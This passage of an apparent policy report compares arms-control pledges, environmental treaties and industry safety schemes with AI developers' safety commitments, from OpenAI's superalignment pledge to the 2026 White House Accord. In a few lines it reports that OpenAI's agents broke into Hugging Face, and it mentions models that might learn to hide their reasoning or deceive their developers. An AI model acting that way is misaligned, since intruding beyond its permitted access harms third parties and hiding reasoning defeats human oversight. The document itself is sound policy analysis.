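| Did they want restraint anyway? | The United States and Britain did, the Soviet Union did not | Only partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Informal evidence | Weak until a defection in 1989 | Good for tests in the air, poor for preparations | Some, from intelligence and former Soviet republics | Good, from colleagues and publications |
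| Result | Massive Soviet breach, but few countries have the weapons | Held for almost three years | Largely carried out | Held until guidelines replaced it |

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of their features, especially since people tend to remember the pledges that worked or failed spectacularly. But in both of the cases that went best, the parties mostly wanted the restraint for their own reasons and would have gained little by cheating secretly. That fits the enforcement model, in which even a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the temptation is small.

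Downs and colleagues would object that a promise achieves little if the parties wanted to do the same thing anyway. That is partly true of the 1991 cuts, since Bush announced his before Gorbachev had responded. But Gorbachev could present his own cuts at home as part of an exchange, and each side could go further because the other was cutting too. Berg's letter likewise gave worried scientists some assurance that they would not lose a race by waiting. So a promise can help people coordinate when each would prefer to hold back, though it can't restrain someone who wouldn't.

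The number of parties matters less than the harm a single breach can do. Suppose each member of a pact has a 95% chance of complying. In a biological weapons pact of 189 countries, nine or ten would cheat on average, but about 180 would have given up the weapons, leaving far fewer places from which a germ could escape or a terrorist could steal it. But if one breach is enough to cause the disaster, even a pact of five has only a 77% chance of preventing it.

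An uncheckable promise is worth having if most parties already want to comply, waiting for verification would be dangerous, and those who keep their word lose little if another party cheats. It is a poor substitute for inspection if a secret breach could give the violator a decisive advantage. The West could tolerate the Soviet biological weapons programme partly because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

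### How AI developers compare

AI companies have much more to gain from cheating than the biologists of 1974 had. A company can use a secret model to write its software and speed up its research without publishing anything. If its rivals have stopped, the advantage could be very large. One uncontrolled system might also harm everyone. In these two ways, a promise to build nothing uncontrollable looks more like the biological weapons ban than like the pledges of 1991.

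It is less clear whether the companies want restraint anyway. Their chief executives endorsed slower progress in September, and more than a thousand employees had asked for help with it in July. The Soviet military never showed that much support for giving up germ weapons. But the companies face the same commercial pressure that tempted the San Francisco team, and Anthropic has already dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

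The AI companies' main advantage is that outsiders can learn informally what they are doing. Employees can resign, join a competitor or talk to a journalist, and customers can see what each new model does. A Soviet scientist had to defect to reveal the truth. Still, the Soviet case shows how few people need to know what a project is for, and that number could fall further as AI systems do more of the research. An unverified promise between the United States and China would be even weaker, because insiders would face greater danger and both governments would have more to gain from secrecy.

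Any promise to stop training more capable models may have the same problem as the testing pause. While training was paused, a company could buy chips, design its next model and prepare its data, then resume with a head start, as the Soviet Union did. A required period of notice would reduce that advantage, since the others could start preparing too. Eisenhower promised notice without saying how much, and the Soviet Union gave two days.

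The companies could more plausibly copy the scientists of 1974 by pausing one kind of experiment for a few months while they wrote rules for it. For instance, they might agree not to train models in ways that could teach the models to hide their reasoning. A company that broke such a promise would gain much less than one that secretly built a stronger model, and would be the first to suffer if its own systems began to deceive it.

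## What do environmental treaties and industry safety schemes show?

The treaties on the ozone layer and on climate change both began with a convention that required no cuts in pollution. Within seven years of the ozone convention, governments had agreed to stop making the worst chemicals, but each country still chooses its own climate target more than thirty years after the climate convention. Schemes that companies run themselves are a closer parallel to an agreement among AI developers, and their results have been equally mixed.

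### How the Montreal Protocol grew

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to cooperate on the problem. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with modest limits. According to the treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), countries had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could wait ten years longer.

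EPA's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* describes how quickly the treaty terms tightened once new data showed that the damage was worse than expected.

| Meeting | Rule for CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 |

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. The treaty's requirement went from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out in about five years. Siméon Campos doubted that a weak safety framework could become strong in that amount of time, though he was asking about industries, not treaties.

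Several features of the treaty made this easier. Expert panels had to assess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, so nobody had to win a political fight to reopen the question. The 50% cut would also happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so the burden of gathering votes fell on governments that wanted weaker terms.

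Governments could also tighten the treaty's existing limits without ratifying anything new. A two-thirds majority was enough if it represented at least half of all consumption, and the change bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical took an amendment, which each country had to ratify separately. The London meeting in June 1990 made both kinds of change. The tighter limits took effect in March 1991, according to a compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, and the amendment followed in 1992.

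Countries that stayed out of the treaty lost trade, because members had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year and later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to non-members.

Finally, substitutes for CFCs were on the way. In March 1988, three weeks after refusing to stop making CFCs, the chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont could expect to sell the substitutes. Developing countries objected a year later that these would cost them too much, and in 1990 the richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the change.

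The treaty's formal checks were weak. Governments reported their own production, imports and exports, and no inspectors visited the factories. But anyone with the right instruments can measure these gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. The method has limits. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, governments discussed a continuing gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the amount in the atmosphere. They encouraged countries to share data voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for more monitoring stations.

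Downs and colleagues' objection that the first cuts required little applies to the 1987 terms, but much less to a complete ban, which went well beyond anything governments had planned in 1987. Bad news about the ozone layer and falling costs probably did more to produce the ban than the voting rules, but the rules let governments act on the news within months.

The treaty also created a new problem, because industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), governments negotiated limits on HFCs for seven years before agreeing in 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

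### Which of these features AI lacks

AI developers could copy the scheduled reviews and the voting rules. An agreement that began with audited compute reports could set a date for a first cap, which would take effect unless most parties objected. No current AI agreement works this way, for political rather than technical reasons.

Trade measures could put some pressure on AI developers that stay outside an agreement. One manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips, so a coalition that included the United States and Taiwan could deny them to outsiders. But a company that refused to join might still train models on chips it already had, or start from a model that someone else had released for download. Trade threats can also backfire. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which linking trade to cooperation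 on a shared problem could help or hurt, depending on how much the parties stood to gain from trade and from cooperation.

AI has no equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but a company that gives up a more capable model gives up what its customers want. The comparison would be much closer if researchers found a way to build equally capable models that were reliably safe, at a similar cost.

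Ozone negotiators also had a better unit of measurement. The treaty multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by a rating of how much ozone a ton of it destroys, so 100 tons of a chemical rated 0.8 count as 80. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating danger from computing power.

### Kyoto had binding targets and good data

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5% by 2008–12. Its designers expected a series of agreements to follow, each with lower limits and more countries. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) calls the design "elegant and audacious" but argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these.

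The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Canada and Japan then demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of staying in. China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them. Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a quarter since 1990 as its economy collapsed. Its allowance was well above what it emitted, and it could sell the surplus. A country that bought the surplus could meet its target even though neither country had acted to cut emissions.

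Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were 25% above it, as everyone could see in the published figures. Kyoto failed because little happened to a country that missed its target, not because of a lack of verification. The penalty was to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, and a country could avoid that by leaving, as Canada did in 2012.

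Barrett contrasts this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs that the World Trade Organization ruled illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In terms of the enforcement model, a violation of Kyoto was almost certain to be detected but led to almost no loss.

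### Does reviewing pledges change what people do?

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country sets for itself. Countries report on their progress, experts review the reports, and every five years governments compare their combined progress with the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Each new pledge is supposed to be stronger than the last. This is close to what AI developers do when they publish their own safety policies and report on them, and to what disclosure laws require.

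Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested pledge and review on 195 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid 5 cents to everyone in the group, so contributing always cost a player more than it directly returned. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every player lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero only if everyone contributed everything. Each group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without also contributing the more expensive red ones.

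The students chose a group target, announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two stages. Nothing they announced was binding, but everyone could see everyone else's pledges and contributions. In some groups the players also graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages of contributions, or at the end.

With or without grades, players on average pledged less than the target and contributed less than they pledged. Grading after the pledges or at the end raised the targets that players proposed by about 13 chips, from a base of 79, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Grading had no direct effect on contributions. Groups that knew they would be graded at the end did best. They contributed 19% more than groups without grades, and their average chance of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. With about ten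 groups of each kind, this improvement fell just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

The timing of the review affected what the players rewarded. When they graded one another before anyone had contributed, they gave good grades for high pledges. When they graded at the end, they gave those who had pledged a lot worse grades for the same contribution, because so many of them had not kept their pledges. A review of AI companies' safety policies before the companies have had to act on them will probably have the same weakness of rewarding ambitious promises.

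Players' contributions were more closely tied to what they expected from others than to what they had pledged themselves. A player who pledged ten more chips contributed about three more, while a player who expected the others to give ten more on average contributed nearly eight more. This doesn't prove that expectations caused the difference, because generous people may expect others to be generous. But players also reacted to what others gave. Groups that were certain to suffer the loss had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, and the other members then cut back in the second. Only one of the 11 most successful groups had such a member.

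The experiment gave reviewers perfect information, which real reviewers never have, and review still had only a small effect on contributions. It was also a single game among strangers, whereas governments and companies meet repeatedly and have reputations to protect. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm, and recommend keeping them and adding other measures. For AI, this suggests that a transparency law will do more to raise companies' stated ambitions than to change their conduct, unless companies also face consequences for that conduct.

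The Paris Agreement has had mixed results. Many countries have strengthened their pledges, and forecasts of future warming have fallen since 2015, though much of that fall is due to cheaper solar panels and batteries. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

### Chemical companies without outside inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The main American trade association responded in 1989 by making all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. It had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The programme was meant to improve safety, environmental performance and the industry's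 image, and a better image could also help members avoid stricter laws.

The codes prescribed actions but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own goal, so it might comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, argued that companies had too much incentive to let others do the work.

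King and Lenox measured the scheme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used reports that American law requires from every sizeable plant that handles toxic chemicals, whether or not its owner belonged to the scheme. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and type.

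Companies were more likely to be members if they polluted more than similar firms, were large, or had well-known names. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. After the researchers adjusted for differences between firms, non-members were cutting their emissions by about 11 percentage points a year more than they had before 1990, while the gain for members was less than 2 points.

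King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that members did worse. The difference in relative performance disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time, though that method is weak here because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully to begin with. The study did not cover accidents, which several of the codes addressed. The safer conclusion is that the scheme did not speed up members' progress on pollution, while the whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half.

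King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". A company with a bad record looked the same as one with a good record, and after an accident it could cite its membership as proof that it took safety seriously. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three underlying problems: bad companies have the most to gain from joining, members can comply only superficially, and each member benefits from the others' efforts. Any AI safety pledge that every developer can sign and no outsider checks faces all three.

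Versions of Responsible Care had spread to the chemical industries of 45 countries by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The scheme also became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had outside verification. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the scheme.

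The reporting law, not the industry's code, was therefore the modest, checkable rule that made the difference. The law set no limit on emissions, but it gave outsiders figures for both members and non-members, which they used to show that a much more ambitious-sounding promise had achieved little. This is an argument for making every AI developer publish comparable data, including those that sign no pact. However, the reporting law took more than a decade to have this effect on Responsible Care.

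### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other operators, visit each plant about every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The public does not see the grades, but the chief executives hear at an annual meeting how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

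INPO could rely on government enforcement as well as embarrassment. King and Lenox report that it twice disclosed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been criticising the plant for years. Early in 1988 INPO's president complained to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top managers soon left.

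The plants became much more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

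INPO later began accrediting training programmes as well. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world set up a similar body to organise inspections across borders. But INPO's visits have also given false assurance. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage, which had taken years to develop.

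King and Lenox argue that INPO did better than Responsible Care because it had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the government could punish an operator that ignored its peers. AI resembles nuclear power only in having few companies. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in their own territory and lost nothing when a neighbour learned to run its plant better. AI companies compete for the same customers, so independent evaluators suit them better than peer evaluators.

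The operators also had a strong common interest, because another serious accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. AI companies may come to share such an interest after a disaster, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July did not lead governments to shut any of them down.

### Garment factories in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them workers in its five clothing factories. Western brands had relied for years on broad codes of conduct covering wages, hours, child labour and safety. They sent auditors for short visits, or asked factories to hire them. Auditors had visited at least two of the Rana Plaza factories but had not checked whether the building was structurally sound, which was outside their task. The year before, a fire in Karachi had killed more than 250 people in a factory that had received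 a respected certificate only weeks earlier.

Within a month of the collapse, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It dropped most of what the codes had covered and dealt only with fire, electrical and structural safety. Engineers who worked for the Accord, not the factories, inspected each building and published their findings with a deadline for every repair. Brands had to help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and did so twice. In one case the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

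More than 200 brands joined, and the Accord eventually covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. By 2018 the factories had made about 85% of the repairs identified in the first inspections, although most had missed their original deadlines. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened in a Bangladeshi clothing factory since.

It is harder to say which part of the design mattered. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies refused to join and set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions much less power. It too inspected factories and cut off those that would not make repairs. When it closed in 2018, it reported that factories had completed more than 90% of the repairs. Both schemes threatened factories with the loss of customers, so that threat may have mattered more than the arbitration clause. Each scheme counted its own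 repairs, so their results should not be compared closely.

The Accord's narrow scope left gaps. In 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory that the Accord's engineers had inspected, killing 13 people. The inspections had not included boilers, and the Accord then began a programme to inspect them. In 2021 a fire killed about 50 people at a food factory outside Dhaka, which no clothing agreement could have covered. But the Accord's scope grew over time. The brands and unions renewed it in 2018, replaced it with an international agreement in 2021, and extended the work to Pakistan in 2023. The agreement still does not cover wages or working hours, which the old codes were supposed to cover.

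### What separated the schemes that grew

| Scheme | Who checks | What a violator risks | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Governments report, scientists measure the air | Lost trade or funding | Partial cuts became bans, and the list of chemicals grew |
| Kyoto Protocol | Governments report, experts review | Very little | Stalled |
| Paris Agreement | Governments report, experts review | Criticism | Stronger pledges from many countries, with no penalty for missing them |
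| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company checks itself | Gentle pressure | Wide membership, outside checks only later |
| INPO | Engineers from INPO and other operators | Higher insurance costs, action by the regulator | Added training, copied abroad |
| Bangladesh Accord | Independent engineers | Lost customers for factories, arbitration for brands | Added boilers and another country |

Penalties separate these cases better than any other factor. In all three schemes whose requirements grew substantially, an outside party could impose a real penalty on violators. In the other three, violators faced little more than disapproval. A disaster doesn't explain the difference, since Responsible Care followed one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Outside inspectors don't explain it either, because the Montreal Protocol had none and INPO relied partly on its members' own engineers.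 An external auditor, such as the White House Accord calls for, can find a violation, but customers, insurers or a regulator would still have to penalize it.

Companies also profited from complying in two of the successful cases. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, and a reactor that shut down less often produced more electricity to sell. An AI agreement on security or reliability might benefit from similar incentives, because customers want secure and reliable products. An agreement to slow down would lack those incentives, so it would need stronger penalties than any of these schemes had.

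The successful schemes grew mostly by doing more of what they already did. The Montreal Protocol expanded from some chemicals to others, and the Accord from wiring and walls to boilers. Neither turned into an agreement about a different kind of problem. By analogy, audited compute reports could plausibly grow into a cap on compute, since the auditors would be counting the same thing. They are much less likely to grow into reliable checks on whether a model is aligned.

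Famous cases are a poor guide to how often schemes grow. Suppose that 10 schemes out of 100 grow, and that researchers write about 8 of those but only 12 of the other 90. Anyone who read all the research would conclude that 40% of schemes grow, when the true figure is 10%. The cases are also unusual because, as Nash points out, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. These schemes therefore began under more outside pressure than most industries ever face. AI companies now face a good deal of such pressure, so the comparison is fairer for them than for most industries.

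The quality of the evidence also differs. Most accounts of Montreal, INPO and the Accord compare conditions before and after, and other things were changing at the same time. King and Lenox used a comparison group, and their result was the least favorable. A similar study of the other schemes might have found them less successful than they appear.

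## What have AI developers' commitments led to since 2023?

Between 2023 and 2026, AI developers missed or withdrew some of their most ambitious safety promises, while governments turned several of the modest ones into law. In September 2026, six companies signed a new voluntary pact at the White House, with the first deadlines on 31 December.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, to be used over four years. Many people remembered this as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which is a much larger promise. If the company's total compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

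The team apparently never got even the smaller amount. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that the company had repeatedly rejected its requests for chips.

An auditor could have checked this promise fairly easily, but no outsider had the right to do so. Compute accounts like those Lifland proposes would probably have revealed the shortfall within a few months. Instead, the public learned of it after ten months, when the people who knew had left and there was no longer a team to receive the chips. The episode is therefore better evidence against promises that nobody verifies than against ambitious ones.

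### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy (RSP), from September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people make biological weapons. But about a week before the release, the company had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders.

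Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to commit itself alone while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests did not clearly show when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security by itself. According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

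In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of some reports. Outsiders can check these promises more easily than they could check whether safeguards had "fallen behind", which was for Anthropic to judge. In the spring, METR criticized Anthropic's evidence, which shows how useful such reports can be, though METR had no power to stop anything.

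Holden Karnofsky, who had defended RSPs in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. He said that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Company insiders rarely report that written commitments can misdirect research, though Karnofsky was defending the decision to drop those requirements. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw the change as a broken promise and a reason to trust Anthropic's remaining promises less.

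In the 2023 debate, Evan Hubinger expected companies to stop if they couldn't show that a dangerous model was safe. Siméon Campos predicted that an exception for dangerous rivals would let them continue. Campos was right about Anthropic, which now cites its rivals' behaviour as the reason it has no firm commitment to pause. Anthropic didn't have to break its earlier commitment, because it had written the commitment itself and could change it.

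### Measured compliance with the 2023 and 2024 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release, publishing what the models could do, and protecting the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Nine more companies signed later.

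Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in 2025, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study can't distinguish poor security from secrecy, though an auditor could have.

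At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 explaining which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. Anyone could check the modest promise to publish, but the more ambitious one depended on each company's own judgement.

Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025, including all the best-known American developers. METR had predicted in 2023 that more than one company would have a reasonably strong policy within months. That prediction was about right on adoption, since OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

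Lily Stelling, Campos and colleagues rated the strength of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. Campos had argued since 2023 that AI companies should meet such standards, so the low scores partly reflect his existing view. Still, a company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored only about 50%.

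Companies sometimes broke even promises that were easy to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Outsiders noticed the missing report at once, but Google suffered little beyond some bad publicity.

The record shows that partial compliance is normal when nobody checks on companies or can penalize them. No independent auditor reviewed any of these commitments, so the record can't show whether audits make companies more likely to comply.

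### What the laws took over

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the clearest link between voluntary practice and law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. In the act's opening section, the legislature found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

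| Rule | What companies were already doing or had promised | What lawmakers or regulators added |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Frameworks, tests, a promise not to go ahead if risks are unacceptable | Reports to a regulator, assigned responsibilities, deadlines for reporting incidents |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Published frameworks and summaries of test results | A duty to follow the framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers, fines of up to $1 million |
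| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Much the same as in California | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |

A 2026 Illinois law added outside audits, which had until then been mostly voluntary.

The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines. The code retains the Seoul promise not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, though each company still defines "acceptable" for itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

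California passed its modest law after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's.

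New York is the best evidence so far that a weak measure can displace a stronger one. Once California had a law that the industry could accept, Governor Hochul could use it as an alternative to the stricter text of New York's bill. But without that alternative, she might have vetoed the bill, as Governor Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047, and New York would then have had no law.

Making companies follow their own frameworks has the side effect of exposing those that promise more to more fines. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for complying with the law, so California could not have fined it simply for dropping the pause from its RSP.

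The law has nevertheless given outsiders something to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken the law, whereas in 2023 it would have been about whether the company was living up to its ideals.

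Paul Christiano predicted that RSPs would make effective regulation more likely, and Hubinger predicted that governments would make them compulsory and then stricter. Governments have since made parts of RSPs compulsory, but outside Illinois and the EU, the laws mostly require companies to describe and follow limits they choose themselves. This is close to what Campos feared lawmakers would accept.

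The next step may be a federal law. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists the White House commitments among the existing building blocks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls the blueprint's approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into national law. This would suit companies that already comply with those rules, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that it would accept anything tougher.

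### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of several technology companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chip designer Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence"). Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

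The text fills one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of any company training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
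2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding." When a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

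Little of this was new to companies that had signed the European code. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital policy department, says the code already requires them to assign four similar responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, providing assurance that the management works, and overseeing all of it. The code also requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and compute. Four of the accord's six signatories had accepted that part of the code. Meta had refused the code but signed the accord, which suggests that lighter terms can attract a company that has rejected stricter ones.

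The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how easily the public could check each one.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That a team exists, but not whether managers listen to it |
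| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Easily |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on compliance | Hardly at all, since the company promises only to try |

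A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies did not promise in December to publish the auditors' findings, which under the accord go to a committee of the company's own board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from a rule limiting the work to accredited firms, but the objection is sound, because a company that can choose a lenient auditor and keep the report private can pass without being safe.

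The accord would be more useful if the board committees did their job. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team alone would not have solved that problem, because staff had already warned the executives. Directors who heard directly from the team and an outside auditor might have overruled them. It is unclear whether directors would do so if it set the company back in the race.

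### The Senate bill blocked the same day

Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Much of this resembles the state laws, but the bill mainly added access before release and standards that the companies did not write themselves. Supporters of modest terms had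 hoped for roughly this kind of growth.

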